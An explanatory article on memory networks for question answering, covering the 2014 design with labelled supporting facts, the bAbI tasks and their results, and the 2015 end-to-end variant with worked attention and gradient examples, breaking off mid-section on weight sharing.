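# Memory networks for question answering: selecting and chaining supporting facts

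## Answering questions from a list of stated facts

A memory network is a neural network that answers questions by storing statements one at a time in a list and looking up the ones it needs. Like other neural networks, it is a set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match known examples. It differs in having the list, called the *memory*, which holds each statement in a separate slot that the network can read when a question arrives. Three researchers at Facebook AI Research published the first version in 2014. Their network scores the stored statements against the question, picks a relevant one and uses it to look for the next. Language models and retrieval systems in 2026 perform the same steps.

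Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014), in *Memory Networks*, illustrated the method with a six-sentence story and the question "Where is the milk now?"

| Slot | Statement | Bearing on the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Joe went to the kitchen. | Out of date by the time Joe puts the milk down |
| 2 | Fred went to the kitchen. | None |
| 3 | Joe picked up the milk. | From here on the milk moves with Joe |
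| 4 | Joe travelled to the office. | Needed: Joe's last move before he puts the milk down |
| 5 | Joe left the milk. | Needed: from here on the milk stays put |
| 6 | Joe went to the bathroom. | None, since the milk no longer moves with him |

The milk is in the office. Statements 5 and 4 are the *supporting facts*, the stored statements a reader needs to derive the answer. Statement 3 helps a human follow the story, but statement 5 implies it, because no character in this simulated world can put down an object he is not carrying.

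Reordering the same six sentences can change the answer. If Joe leaves the milk before he travels to the office, the milk is in the kitchen. If he leaves it after going to the bathroom, it is in the bathroom. The relevant statements also depend on the question. "Where is Joe?" requires only statement 6, while "Where was Joe before the office?" requires statements 1 and 4. A system therefore has to keep all the statements until it receives the question.

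The simplest way to look for a supporting fact is to count the words that each statement shares with the question. "Where is the milk now?" shares "the" and "milk" with statements 3 and 5, and only "the" with the others. Word overlap therefore ranks statement 5, the first supporting fact, at the top, tied with statement 3. It ranks statement 4, the second supporting fact, no higher than the remaining statements, because statement 4 doesn't mention the milk. The two supporting facts are linked by Joe, who is a *bridge entity*, meaning a person, object or place that connects supporting facts but isn't named in the question. A system has grounds to search for statements about Joe only after it finds "Joe left the milk". Those statements place him in the kitchen, the office and the bathroom, so the system must also pick out his latest move before he put down the milk. Each round of scoring the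 memory and reading from it is a *hop*, and a question that requires two or more supporting facts is a *multi-hop question*.

### Scoring a match with vectors

Counting the words shared by a question and a statement is already a calculation with vectors, or lists of numbers. Each sentence's list has one position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 if the sentence contains the word and a 0 if it does not. Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the products gives their *inner product*, which is the number of shared words.

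When sentences are represented as long lists of ones and zeros, with one position per word, "left" and "dropped" never match, however similar their meaning. Memory networks replace these lists with *embeddings*, shorter vectors whose values the network learns in training. Words that play the same role in the training questions can end up with similar vectors, so a statement can score well against a question even if they share almost no words. In the simplest version, the embedding of a sentence is the sum of the embeddings of its words. That sum discards word order, so "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" get the same vector.

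The inner product gives each statement a score, which can be any number. To turn scores into shares that add up to 1, many networks apply the *softmax* function, which raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

In an invented example with two-number embeddings, the question is (1, 2), statement 5 is (1, 1), statement 3 is (0, 1) and statement 4 is (1, 0). The question's inner product with statement 5 is 1×1 + 2×1 = 3, and its inner products with statements 3 and 4 are 2 and 1. Raising e to these powers gives 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2. Dividing each by this sum gives the *attention weights*, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Increasing a statement's inner product by 1 multiplies its weight, relative to the others, by e, or about 2.72.

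Under *hard selection*, the network reads only the highest-scoring statement, here statement 5. Under *soft selection*, it reads an average of all the statements' vectors, weighted by their shares, so statement 4 still contributes 9% of the result. The 2014 network used hard selection. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) switched to soft selection because its weights change smoothly with the parameters, which lets training trace an error in the answer back to the scores that caused it. Hard selection prevents this because a change in the parameters either leaves the choice the same or switches it abruptly to another statement.

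How a network learns to choose supporting facts depends on its training data. In *strong supervision*, each training question comes with its answer and labels for the supporting facts. For the milk question, these would be "office" and statements 5 and 4. The network does not receive the labels during testing. In *weak supervision*, the training data contain only statements, questions and answers, so the network has to work out which statements matter. It can use the answer "office" as a clue to statement 4, the only one that contains the word, but the answer gives no clue to statement 5. Most collections of real questions do not label supporting facts, so a method that depends on these labels has limited practical use.

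### Why one vector lost individual facts

The standard neural network for text in 2014 was the recurrent network, which processes words one at a time and stores what it has processed in a single vector of fixed length, the hidden state. After each word it computes a new state from the old state and the word, h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)). When the question arrives, that vector is the network's only record of the story. For the milk story, the vector would have to encode where Joe and Fred are, who has the milk, and the order of Joe's movements, in case the question is where he was before the office.

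Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, tested how well translation works when a sentence is compressed into a fixed-length vector. One recurrent network turned an English sentence into a vector, and a second produced French from it. On the BLEU scale, which rates a translation by its overlap with a human one, the system scored 21.0 on test sentences of 10 to 20 words and 13.9 on sentences of all lengths. A conventional system that translated phrase by phrase scored 32.0 and 33.3. In translating one long sentence that mentioned a phone number, China and India, the recurrent system left out all three and added governance and democracy. Cho and colleagues hypothesized that a fixed-length vector lacks the capacity for a long sentence, and that a network may "sacrifice" some topics to keep others. However, they had trained their networks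 only on sentences of up to 30 words, so unfamiliar length may account for some of the drop.

Weston and colleagues made the same diagnosis for stories, that a recurrent network's memory was too small and was not divided into compartments from which a single fact could be retrieved intact. Their results on simulated stories were consistent with this. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with extra machinery for holding on to information, answered 64.8% of questions about people correctly when the person was last mentioned one step back, and 35.2% when the last mention could be up to five steps back. A plain recurrent network's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 23.8%.

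Recurrent designs have since returned because their computation per word stays constant however long the text grows, but they still have their old weakness in recalling earlier text. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, compared four modern recurrent designs with softmax attention, which keeps every earlier position of the text and weights it as in the worked example above. They looked at rare word pairs that had already occurred once in the same text, where a model could predict the second word by remembering the first occurrence. The recurrent models' prediction error on these words was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than softmax attention's 0.89, while all the designs had nearly the same error on other words. But a single recurrent layer that they trained directly on recall retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 stored pairs. The number of pairs a layer could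 hold grew in proportion to the size of its state. The limit suspected in 2014 is therefore real, but ordinary training on text leaves much of the capacity unused.

A memory with a separate slot for each statement can store new statements without altering earlier ones. However, the basic design has to score every slot for each question.

### The bAbI tasks

A network that stores facts intact must still pick the right ones, and in 2014 researchers had few ways to tell which kinds of question a network could handle. In *Memory Networks*, the slides for their 2015 conference talk, Weston, Chopra and Bordes criticized a collection of 660 children's stories with multiple-choice questions. They said it had too little text to train on and that shallow methods did about as well as elaborate ones. They also said nobody could tell why a model gave a wrong answer, because each question might require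 a different kind of reasoning.

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the bAbI tasks, a set of 20 artificial tests. The idea came from software testing, where programmers check one function at a time. Each task tests one skill, as simply and as independently of the others as possible. Every answer is a word or a list of words that can be marked right or wrong, and a person who reads the language could in principle score 100%.

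The text comes from a simulated world like that of an old text adventure game. People move between places, pick things up, put them down and hand them over, and the rules forbid impossible actions such as taking an object someone else is holding. The simulator generates each story as bare commands ("joe get football"), which a simple grammar turns into English, using "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took" for the same command. A typical story uses four people, six places and three objects. Weston and colleagues put the vocabulary at 150 words, while Sukhbaatar and colleagues counted 177 in the version they used.

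Because the program tracks the state of its world at every moment, it can generate both the correct answers and the supporting-fact labels automatically. According to the documentation of *bAbI tasks*, a later rewrite of the generator code, the program records what a reader would know after each line and which line supplied each piece of knowledge. A sample story on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, includes the question "Where is Daniel?" three times. The first two times, the answer is the hallway and the label points to line 4. Daniel then travels to the office in line 11, so both the answer and the label change the third time.

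Five of the tasks come up repeatedly in later work on memory networks. The samples below condense the published ones.

| Task | Statements | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2: two supporting facts | John is in the playground and picks up the football; Bob goes to the kitchen | Where is the football? | playground |
| 3: three supporting facts | John picks up the apple, goes to the office, goes on to the kitchen and drops it | Where was the apple before the kitchen? | office |
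| 16: basic induction | Lily is a swan and her colour is white; Greg is another swan; Bernhard is green | What colour is Greg? | white |
| 17: positional reasoning | The blue square has the triangle to its right and the red square on top of it | Is the red square to the left of the triangle? | yes |
| 19: path finding | The hallway has the kitchen to its north and the den to its east | How do you get from the den to the kitchen? | west, north |

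Tasks 2 and 3 repeat the milk problem, with one link to follow in task 2 and two in task 3. The argument about word overlap can be checked against a baseline that predicted answers from the word sequences of all sentences sharing a word with the question. It got 36% on task 1, which needs one supporting fact, and 2% on task 2. Task 16 also needs three statements, but its answer is a guess based on one white swan, since the story doesn't rule out swans of other colors. The answers to tasks 17 and 19 aren't in any statement. In the sample for task 17, a system has to turn "right of" into "left of" and combine two spatial relations. In task 19, after finding the relevant statements, it still has to search for a route and reverse directions along the way.

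Comparing a model's scores on tasks 1 to 3 does not isolate how well it chains facts, because the stories get longer as the number of supporting facts rises from one to three. Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021), in *Dyna-bAbI*, counted an average of 6 sentences per story in task 1, 15.5 in task 2 and 51.9 in task 3. A poor result on task 3 may therefore come from the length of the chain or from the number of irrelevant sentences. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses a much longer version of task 3, with the facts scattered through passages from books, up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in all. It describes this version as a test that even frontier language models have not saturated.

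The original release gave 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions per task, and a larger version with 10,000 training questions followed. Weston and colleagues counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy, though a footnote calls both that threshold and the 1,000 training questions arbitrary. Papers often compare models by the number of tasks they fail, which treats 94% accuracy the same as 20%. Weston and colleagues also released the tasks in Hindi and in a scrambled form that no human can read. A model that learns from the training stories, rather than drawing on outside knowledge of English, should do about equally well on all three versions.

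Weston and colleagues argued that if a model fails one of the benchmark's 20 tasks, there are likely real-world problems of the same kind that it will also fail. A model that passes all 20 is still "not necessarily close to full reasoning", and its makers should also show that it works on real data. Failures need some care to interpret. The 2014 network, for example, was bound to fail the path-finding task in its standard form because it could output only one word and the task requires two. This is a real limitation in the form of its answers, but it reveals little about whether the network can find a route.

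In every bAbI task, the test stories come from the same generator settings as the training stories, so models are never tested on a new combination of skills. Tamari and colleagues built tests that mix skills, such as tracking an object (task 2) and working out whom "he" refers to (task 11). Models that had nearly solved the separate tasks did much worse on the mixtures. Tamari and colleagues also pointed to earlier findings of *shortcuts* in the data, patterns that yield the right answer without the reasoning a question is meant to test. Weston and colleagues had planned for harder tests that combine skills, and published their simulator so that others could write them. Tamari and colleagues found that six years later, most researchers were still using the original 20 tasks.

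## The first memory network and its labelled supporting facts (2014–2015)

The 2014 design consists of a memory and four components, which Weston and colleagues labelled I, G, O and R.

| Component | General job | What the 2014 version does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I (input feature map) | Converts incoming text into an internal form | Passes each sentence on unchanged |
| G (generalization) | Updates the memory | Writes the sentence into the next empty slot |
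| O (output feature map) | Reads the memory | Selects one or two supporting facts |
| R (response) | Produces the answer | Scores every word in the vocabulary and returns the best |

For an input x, the network updates each memory slot, mᵢ = G(mᵢ, I(x), m), then reads the memory, o = O(I(x), m), and produces a response, r = R(o). It still stores new statements after training, but its learned parameters stay fixed.

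The general definition allows much more than the version Weston and colleagues built. G could update old entries using new ones, hence the name "generalization", or overwrite the least useful entry once the memory is full. They left both ideas for later. Their G stores each statement as text and never changes it. They didn't store vectors because embeddings change throughout training, so a stored vector would go out of date. With so simple a G, nearly all the processing happens in O and R. Scoring every slot is practical for a short story, but for a memory of 14 million facts they added a shortcut that scores only some of the slots.

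### Two selections and an answer word

O and R both rely on one formula for how well two pieces of text match:

s(x, y) = Φx(x)ᵀ Uᵀ U Φy(y)

Φx(x) and Φy(y) are lists of ones and zeros that mark which words appear in each text. U is a matrix with a column of learned numbers for each word, and each column had 100 numbers in the story experiments. Multiplying U by either list adds up the columns for the words present, so the formula is the inner product of the two texts' summed word embeddings.

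Each word has three columns in U. The network uses one when the word is in the question, another when it is in a fact already selected, and the third when it is in a statement under consideration. The conference slides by Weston and colleagues write these as "Q:football", "Q2:football" and "D:football". A version with a single column per word did worse, and multiplying out the formula suggests why. The score is a sum over all pairs of a word from x and a word from y, and each pair contributes the inner product of its two columns. With separate columns, "left" in a selected fact can contribute a high number when paired with "travelled" in a new statement, without making the two words interchangeable elsewhere.

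Writing f₁ and f₂ for the selected facts, the network answers a question x in three steps:

f₁ = the statement m with the highest s_O(x, m)

f₂ = the statement m with the highest s_O([x, f₁], m)

r = the word w with the highest s_R([x, f₁, f₂], w)

The square brackets mean that the network pools the texts inside them before scoring. s_O and s_R have the same form but separate matrices.

To answer "Where is the milk now?", O scores all six statements in the milk story and selects "Joe left the milk". It adds this statement to the question, scores the memory again and selects "Joe travelled to the office". R then scores every word in the vocabulary against the question and the two facts, and "office" scores highest.

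A wrong selection at the first step can lead to a wrong answer. "Joe picked up the milk" shares as many words with the question as the correct first fact does. If O selected it instead, the natural next fact would be Joe's last move before he picked up the milk, and the answer would be "kitchen". The same statement is also a strong candidate at the second step, where the question's words count again, because it shares "milk" with the question and both "Joe" and "milk" with the first fact. To select the journey to the office, the network has to learn numbers for pairs of verbs that outweigh this overlap.

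### Training each selection separately

Weston and colleagues trained the network with a *margin ranking loss*, a penalty that applies whenever a wrong choice scores too close to the right one. For a question x with labelled facts f₁ and f₂ and correct answer r, the loss is the sum of three lines:

Σ max(0, γ − s_O(x, f₁) + s_O(x, f̄))

Σ max(0, γ − s_O([x, f₁], f₂) + s_O([x, f₁], f̄′))

Σ max(0, γ − s_R([x, f₁, f₂], r) + s_R([x, f₁, f₂], r̄))

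The top line compares the correct first fact with every other statement f̄. The middle line does the same for the second fact, given the correct first fact. The bottom line compares the correct answer with every other word r̄, given both correct facts. The margin γ was 0.1 in the story experiments. Suppose "Joe left the milk" is the correct fact and scores 0.50, while "Joe went to the bathroom" scores 0.45. The penalty is 0.1 − 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.05, and training adjusts U to push the scores apart. Once the correct statement leads by at least 0.1, the penalty is zero and the pair causes no further update. To save time, each training step samples one wrong alternative per line instead of computing the full sum.

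None of these lines can be computed without labels for f₁ and f₂. The error from a wrong answer can't replace those labels, because it changes only R's matrix, not O's selections.

The labels also make training easier than testing. The middle and bottom lines always start from correct facts during training, but at test time the network has to continue from whatever it selected, and it hasn't been trained to recover from a wrong first choice.

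### Recency and unfamiliar words

A list of the words in a statement doesn't record when the statement arrived. "Where is Joe?" matches "Joe went to the kitchen" and "Joe went to the bathroom" equally well, though only the later one is still true. The obvious remedy is to add each statement's position in the memory as a feature, but Weston and colleagues described absolute times as "tricky to get to work". They had more success comparing two statements at a time:

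s(x, y, y′) = Φx(x)ᵀ Uᵀ U (Φy(y) − Φy(y′) + Φt(x, y, y′))

A positive result means that y ranks above y′, and a negative result means the reverse. Φt adds three binary features that record whether x is older than y, whether x is older than y′, and whether y is older than y′. The subtraction cancels the words the two statements share. "Joe went to the kitchen" and "Joe went to the bathroom" then differ only in the room and their age, so the network can learn to favor the more recent of two similar statements. O goes through the memory and compares each statement with the best one so far, which takes five comparisons for six statements.

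When the network searches for a second fact, x includes the first one, so the features also record which statements came before that fact. In the milk story, the network can use this to select Joe's move to the office rather than his later move to the bathroom. During training, each labelled fact appears in the loss both as y and as y′, because it may take either position when O runs through the memory.

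Names that never occurred in training have no column in U, so Weston and colleagues represented such a word by its neighbors, with one set of columns for words to its left and another for words to its right. In the slides' example, "Then Boromir goes to the office", the features for "Boromir" are "Then" on the left and "goes" and "to" on the right. To train these columns, they treated some known words as unknown part of the time. They also added features that mark words occurring in both the question and a statement, because low-dimensional embeddings capture exact matches poorly.

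Weston and colleagues tested this method on a story about characters from *The Lord of the Rings*, using a network trained only on their simulated stories. Bilbo leaves the ring in the Shire. Frodo gets it, travels to Mount Doom, drops it there and returns to the Shire, and Bilbo goes to the Grey Havens. The network correctly placed the ring at Mount Doom, Frodo in the Shire and Bilbo in the Grey Havens. Without the features for unknown words, it failed completely. One story with three questions is weak evidence, and only the nouns were new, since the sentence patterns came from the simulator. Still, the network must have learned something about dropping and carrying that didn't depend on who was doing it.

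### Results on simulated stories

The main test used a simulated world with four characters, three objects and five rooms. Weston and colleagues generated 7,000 statements and 3,000 questions for training, and the same number for testing. To make a question, the simulator picked a recent sentence and asked about the person or object in it. In the easier setting it always picked the last sentence, and in the harder one it could pick any of the last five. Some questions about people asked where they had been before their current location. The facts needed to answer a question about an object could be up to 65 sentences back.

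The text arrived as a stream of words, with statements joined by "then", "after that" or a semicolon, so another learned component had to decide where each statement ended before G could store it. This component also learned from the supporting-fact labels, which taught it to treat "Bill is in the kitchen" as complete but not "Bill is in the".

| Model | People, last sentence | People and objects, last sentence | People, last five sentences | People and objects, last five sentences |
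| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain recurrent network | 60.9% | 27.9% | 23.8% | 17.8% |
| LSTM | 64.8% | 49.1% | 35.2% | 29.0% |
| Memory network, one hop, no time features | 31.0% | 24.0% | 21.9% | 18.5% |
| Memory network, one hop, time features | 60.2% | 42.5% | 60.8% | 44.4% |
| Memory network, two hops, time features | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

In the hardest setting, time features raised the accuracy of the one-hop network from 18.5% to 44.4%, and a second hop raised it to 99.9%. Weston and colleagues did not report two hops without time features, so the results don't show what the second hop would achieve alone.

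The second hop helps on questions that need a second fact, so the size of the gain also depends on the mix of questions. In a separate run that left out the "before" questions and supplied the sentences already split, one hop with time features reached 73% accuracy and two hops reached 99.4%. For questions about a person's current location, one hop with time features was enough, answering 99.9% correctly in the easier setting.

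The comparison with the recurrent networks is less clean because they learned from answers alone, while the memory network also had labels for the supporting facts, which recurrent networks can't easily use. The gap between 29.0% and 99.9% therefore reflects both the separate slots and the extra supervision. Labels and slots were not sufficient, since the one-hop network without time features had both and did about as well as the plain recurrent network. But the labels let the memory network learn from few examples. With 100 training questions, the two-hop network got 49.8% in the hardest setting, well above the LSTM's result with 3,000. With 500 questions, it got 95.1%.

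Another experiment better shows what selection contributes. Weston and colleagues replaced R with an LSTM that writes a full sentence, such as "the milk is in the kitchen". An answer counted as correct if it named the right place and didn't name a wrong person or object. When the LSTM received the question and the two selected facts, 91.0% of its answers were correct in the hardest setting. An LSTM that read the whole story, and had to find the relevant facts itself, got 14.0%.

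A decade later, Das, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?*, gave supporting-fact labels to recurrent designs as well. They trained three models on the two-fact bAbI task: MemReasoner, a language model that repeatedly reads a separate memory, and the Recurrent Memory Transformer and Mamba, which both carry information forward in a state of fixed size. On stories of the original length, the two recurrent models were nearly perfect without any labels. MemReasoner reached only 38%, mostly because of errors at the second hop. Labels on 1% of the training questions raised this to 76%, and labels on all of them made it nearly perfect.

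The order reversed when Das and colleagues padded the test stories with irrelevant text from books. The recurrent models' accuracy fell sharply, and labels on all their training questions helped little or not at all. MemReasoner trained with full labels remained 50% to 70% accurate on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. This suggests that labels are most useful to a model with a distinct step for selecting facts, where they can correct the selection directly. The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because MemReasoner's labels served as targets for its memory reads, while the recurrent models had to reproduce the supporting facts as text.

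### Three extensions for the bAbI tasks

On the 20 bAbI tasks, with 1,000 training questions each, the original network averaged 75% accuracy and passed seven tasks. Weston and colleagues had expected several of the failures because the network always selected two facts, gave one-word answers and ignored word order. They made three changes to the network.

To vary the number of hops, they added a special "stop" fact with its own learned embedding. O keeps selecting facts, each time taking into account all those it has found so far, until the stop fact gets the highest score or it reaches a limit of ten. A stop word does the same job in R, so the network can answer with a list. To capture word order, they added sequences of two and three words (*n-grams*) to the single words in each text. "North of the" and "bedroom north of" then have columns of their own. Finally, they replaced the simple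 sum of word embeddings with a small neural network:

E(x) = tanh(W tanh(Φx(x)ᵀU))

W is another learned matrix, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The score is still an inner product of embeddings, but the embeddings are now nonlinear functions of the words.

| Task | Original | Stop signal | Stop signal and n-grams | Stop signal and nonlinear score | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
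| 3: three supporting facts | 20% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 4: two-argument relations | 71% | 69% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| 6: yes/no questions | 47% | 52% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| 7: counting | 68% | 78% | 86% | 83% | 85% |
| 15: basic deduction | 74% | 73% | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| 16: basic induction | 27% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 17: positional reasoning | 54% | 46% | 49% | 57% | 65% |
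| 19: path finding | 0% | 9% | 3% | 15% | 36% |
| Mean of all 20 tasks | 75% | 79% | 83% | 87% | 93% |

With all three changes, the network passed 16 tasks. The LSTM, again trained without fact labels, averaged 49%. A single memory network trained on all the tasks together averaged 92%, so the skills could share one set of embeddings with little loss of accuracy.

Most of the gains have a clear cause. Tasks 3 and 16 need more than two facts, and the stop signal alone brought both to 100%. Task 4 depends on word order, and n-grams solved it. The nonlinear score made little difference to tasks 4 and 15, the two word-order tasks in the table, but it solved yes/no questions, which n-grams barely improved.

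### What a linear score cannot express

The original network answered only 47% of yes/no questions correctly, no better than chance. This surprised Weston and colleagues because these questions need only one supporting fact. In hindsight, they attributed the failure to the linear score, which cannot relate a question, a fact and an answer jointly.

The network can't learn to answer both "Is John in the playground?" and "Is John in the hallway?" correctly when the supporting fact may be either "John moved to the playground" or "John moved to the hallway". It answers "yes" if that word outscores "no". Because the score is a sum over pairs of words, the lead of "yes" over "no" is a number that depends only on the question plus a number that depends only on the fact. Suppose these numbers are a and b for the two questions, and c and d for the two facts. When the places match, the answer should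 be "yes", so a + c and b + d must be positive. When they differ, the answer should be "no", so a + d and b + c must be negative. But each pair of sums adds up to a + b + c + d, which can't be both positive and negative.

The nonlinear version avoids this because it applies tanh after combining the words of the question and the fact, so the effect of a fact on the answer can depend on the question.

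The same limit applies to the choice of a second fact. A footnote by Weston and colleagues points out that with a linear score,

s_O([x, f₁], m) = s_O(x, m) + s_O(f₁, m)

A statement's score is its match with the question plus its match with the first fact. The first fact can raise or lower the score, but it can't change how the question's words affect it. This was good enough for the simulated stories, where a few verbs largely determine which statement should come next. It would work less well when the right next fact depends on a particular combination of question and first fact.

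### Greedy selection and the two hardest tasks

The extended network still failed four tasks: counting, lists, positional reasoning and path finding. With more training data, it reached the 95% pass mark on lists (5,000 examples) and counting (10,000), but it still failed positional reasoning and path finding with 10,000. Positional reasoning has yes/no answers, so the network's 65% accuracy is only 15 points better than guessing. Weston and colleagues concluded that the two unsolved tasks seem to need "a general search algorithm" built into the way the network selects facts.

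A memory network selects facts *greedily*, taking the highest-scoring fact at each hop and never revisiting that choice, even if the next hop turns up nothing useful. Finding a route can require backtracking, because a path that starts in a plausible direction may not reach the destination.

Weston and colleagues tested one system that avoided greedy choices, a structured support vector machine. This older kind of trained classifier scored whole combinations of up to three facts and selected the best one. It got 49% on path finding, against 36% for the memory network, but only 17% on task 3, where the memory network got 100%. They suspected that ranking so many combinations created more chances for error, and a story of 50 statements contains 19,600 sets of three. The classifier also used language-analysis tools trained on other data, so its lead on path finding may not come only from scoring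 combinations.

Whether a task involved search was a poor predictor of its difficulty. In the lecture slides *Memory Networks for Language Understanding*, Weston also predicted trouble with basic deduction because it "effectively involves search", though he allowed that the task might be simple enough. The extended network passed it with 100 training examples.

Lee, He and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning in Vector Space*, argued instead that positional reasoning and path finding are difficult because they mix two independent relations, one for north and south (or above and below) and one for east and west (or right and left). A system has to follow both while keeping them separate. In their account, the other 18 tasks can be reduced to chains of a single relation, such as belonging to a place or a person. For example, if the football is with Mary and Mary is in the garden, then the football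 is in the garden.

To test this, Lee and colleagues designed vector encodings by hand. In path finding, each place is a vector and each direction a matrix. "The office is south of the bedroom" becomes o = Sb, and the matrix for north is the inverse of S, so the same statement also encodes that the bedroom is north of the office. A route from the garden to the bedroom is a pair of directions whose matrices turn the garden's vector into the bedroom's. With four directions, there are only 16 pairs to try. Positional reasoning needs different matrices, because if one object is above a second and the second is above a third, the first is still just "above" the third. The system scored 100% on both tasks and at least 99.5% on all the others. They traced the remaining errors to ambiguous or wrong answers in the data.

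This shows that the tasks need very little search, if any, but not that a network could learn to solve them, because people worked out the encodings. *Reading Comprehension using Entity-based Memory Network* (2016) similarly states that anyone who reverse-engineers the simulator's rules can easily reach 100% on bAbI.

Networks that learned from examples soon gave stronger evidence. *Towards Neural Network-based Reasoning* (2015) introduced the Neural Reasoner and tested it on these two tasks. According to figures cited by Lee and colleagues, it reached 97.9% accuracy on positional reasoning and 87.0% on path finding with 10,000 training examples. The model has no search procedure, and each of its several layers builds new versions of the statements and the question. Lee and colleagues suggested that this lets it turn "x is north of y" into "y is south of x". *Tracking the World State with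 Recurrent Entity Networks* (2016) reported error rates of 0.5% on positional reasoning and 2.3% on path finding with the same amount of training data.

The extended memory network had failed with that many examples too, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference. The more likely explanation is that G stores each statement and never changes it. O can find "The den is east of the hallway", but nothing in the network turns it into "The hallway is west of the den", the form needed for a route from the den to the hallway.

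## Learning to select facts from answers alone (2015)

The 2014 network needed labels marking the supporting facts during training, because an error in its answer could not correct its choice of facts. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) removed this obstacle in *Weakly Supervised Memory Networks* by replacing each hard choice with a weighted average of the facts. They later revised the paper and renamed it *End-To-End Memory Networks*. "End-to-end" means that the error in the answer alone trains every part of the network.

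### A single hop

The end-to-end network turns each statement into two vectors. The input vector mᵢ determines how well the statement matches the question, and the output vector cᵢ is what the network reads if it does match. In the simplest version, both are sums of word embeddings, taken from two separate matrices, A and C:

mᵢ = Σⱼ A xᵢⱼ

cᵢ = Σⱼ C xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ stands for the j-th word of statement i, written as a list with a single 1 at that word's place in the vocabulary. A third matrix, B, turns the question into a vector u in the same way. The network then scores the statements, reads from them and answers:

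pᵢ = softmax(uᵀmᵢ)

o = Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ

â = softmax(W(o + u))

The attention weights pᵢ add up to 1, and o is the average of the output vectors, weighted by pᵢ. The last line adds the question to o, and the matrix W turns the sum into a probability for every possible answer.

Having two vectors per statement lets the network find a statement by one part of its content and read another part. For example, "Joe travelled to the office" should match well in a search for Joe, but the network has to read the office from it. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also match with one set of vectors and read from another.

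The network treats a list of answers as a single vocabulary entry, so it chooses between answers such as "south, west" and "north, north" as it would between single words. This removes the limit that kept the original 2014 network from answering path-finding questions.

### Reading again with what the first hop found

To chain facts, the network adds what it has read to the question and scores the memory again:

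u′ = u + o

It repeats this for a fixed number of hops, K, and computes the answer from the last sum. Most of the bAbI experiments used three hops, whether a question needed one fact or three. The extended 2014 network used a stop signal instead of a fixed number of hops.

In this invented example of the arithmetic, each vector has one number for every person, object and room, and any number not listed is zero. The question "Where is the milk?" becomes the vector "milk 3".

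| Statement | Input vector | Output vector | Weight at hop 1 | Weight at hop 2, same input vectors | Weight at hop 2, new vector for the first statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joe picked up the milk | milk 1, Joe 1 | Joe 4 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Joe travelled to the office | Joe 1, office 1 | office 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| Fred went to the kitchen | Fred 1, kitchen 1 | kitchen 4 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

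At hop 1 the inner products are 3, 0 and 0, and the softmax turns them into 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05. The network reads 0.91 × 4 = 3.64 for Joe and 0.18 each for the office and the kitchen. Adding this to the question gives u′ = (milk 3, Joe 3.64, office 0.18, kitchen 0.18).

The query now contains Joe, which the search for the second fact requires. But it also still contains the milk, and the first statement mentions both. With the same input vectors as before, the first statement scores 3 + 3.64 = 6.64 and the statement about the journey to the office scores 3.82, so hop 2 reads the first statement again with a weight of 0.94.

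Giving hop 2 its own input embedding fixes this. If that embedding represents the first statement as "Joe 0.5" only, the statement's score drops to 1.82, and the statement about the journey to the office gets a weight of 0.86. Suppose W then scores each room by that room's number in the final sum. The office gets 3.62 and the kitchen 0.27, so the office is 97% likely if these are the only two candidates. If hop 2 returns to the first statement instead, the office is only 55% likely.

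### How an error in the answer reaches every hop

The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. In the example, this penalty is 0.59 when hop 2 rereads the first statement and 0.03 when it reads the office statement. Training has to lower the penalty from 0.59 to 0.03 in small steps, without a label that points to the office statement.

Suppose a training step lowers the first statement's milk number at hop 2 from 1 to 0.9. The weight of the journey to the office rises from 0.056 to 0.074, the office becomes slightly more likely, and the penalty drops from 0.59 to 0.56. Because the penalty dropped, training continues in the same direction. Hard selection would give the same answer before and after this step, so the penalty would not change and could not guide training.

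The general rule follows from the derivative of the softmax. Let L be the penalty, sᵢ the score of statement i, and g the gradient of L with respect to o, meaning how fast the penalty changes with each number in o. Then

∂L/∂sᵢ = pᵢ gᵀ(cᵢ − o)

Training raises the score of statement i if reading more of it would lower the penalty, compared with the current average, and lowers the score if reading more would raise the penalty. For an earlier hop, g also includes the effect of o on what later hops select. The penalty for a wrong answer can therefore correct the first hop, even though the first fact doesn't contain the answer word.

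This works less well when the hops depend on each other. Reading "Joe picked up the milk" at hop 1 lowers the penalty only if hop 2 already makes some use of Joe, and hop 2 can learn to use Joe only if hop 1 already supplies information about him. The formula also multiplies each correction by the statement's own weight, so a statement with a weight of 0.001 receives almost no correction, even if the answer depends on it.

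*An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (Chaudhari and Mithal, 2019) describes the design as generalizing attention from a single sequence to a large database of sequences. But Sukhbaatar and colleagues warned that such smooth lookups might not scale to larger memories.

### Two ways of sharing weights

A three-hop network that shared no matrices would have eight of them, an A and a C for each hop plus B and W. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this number.

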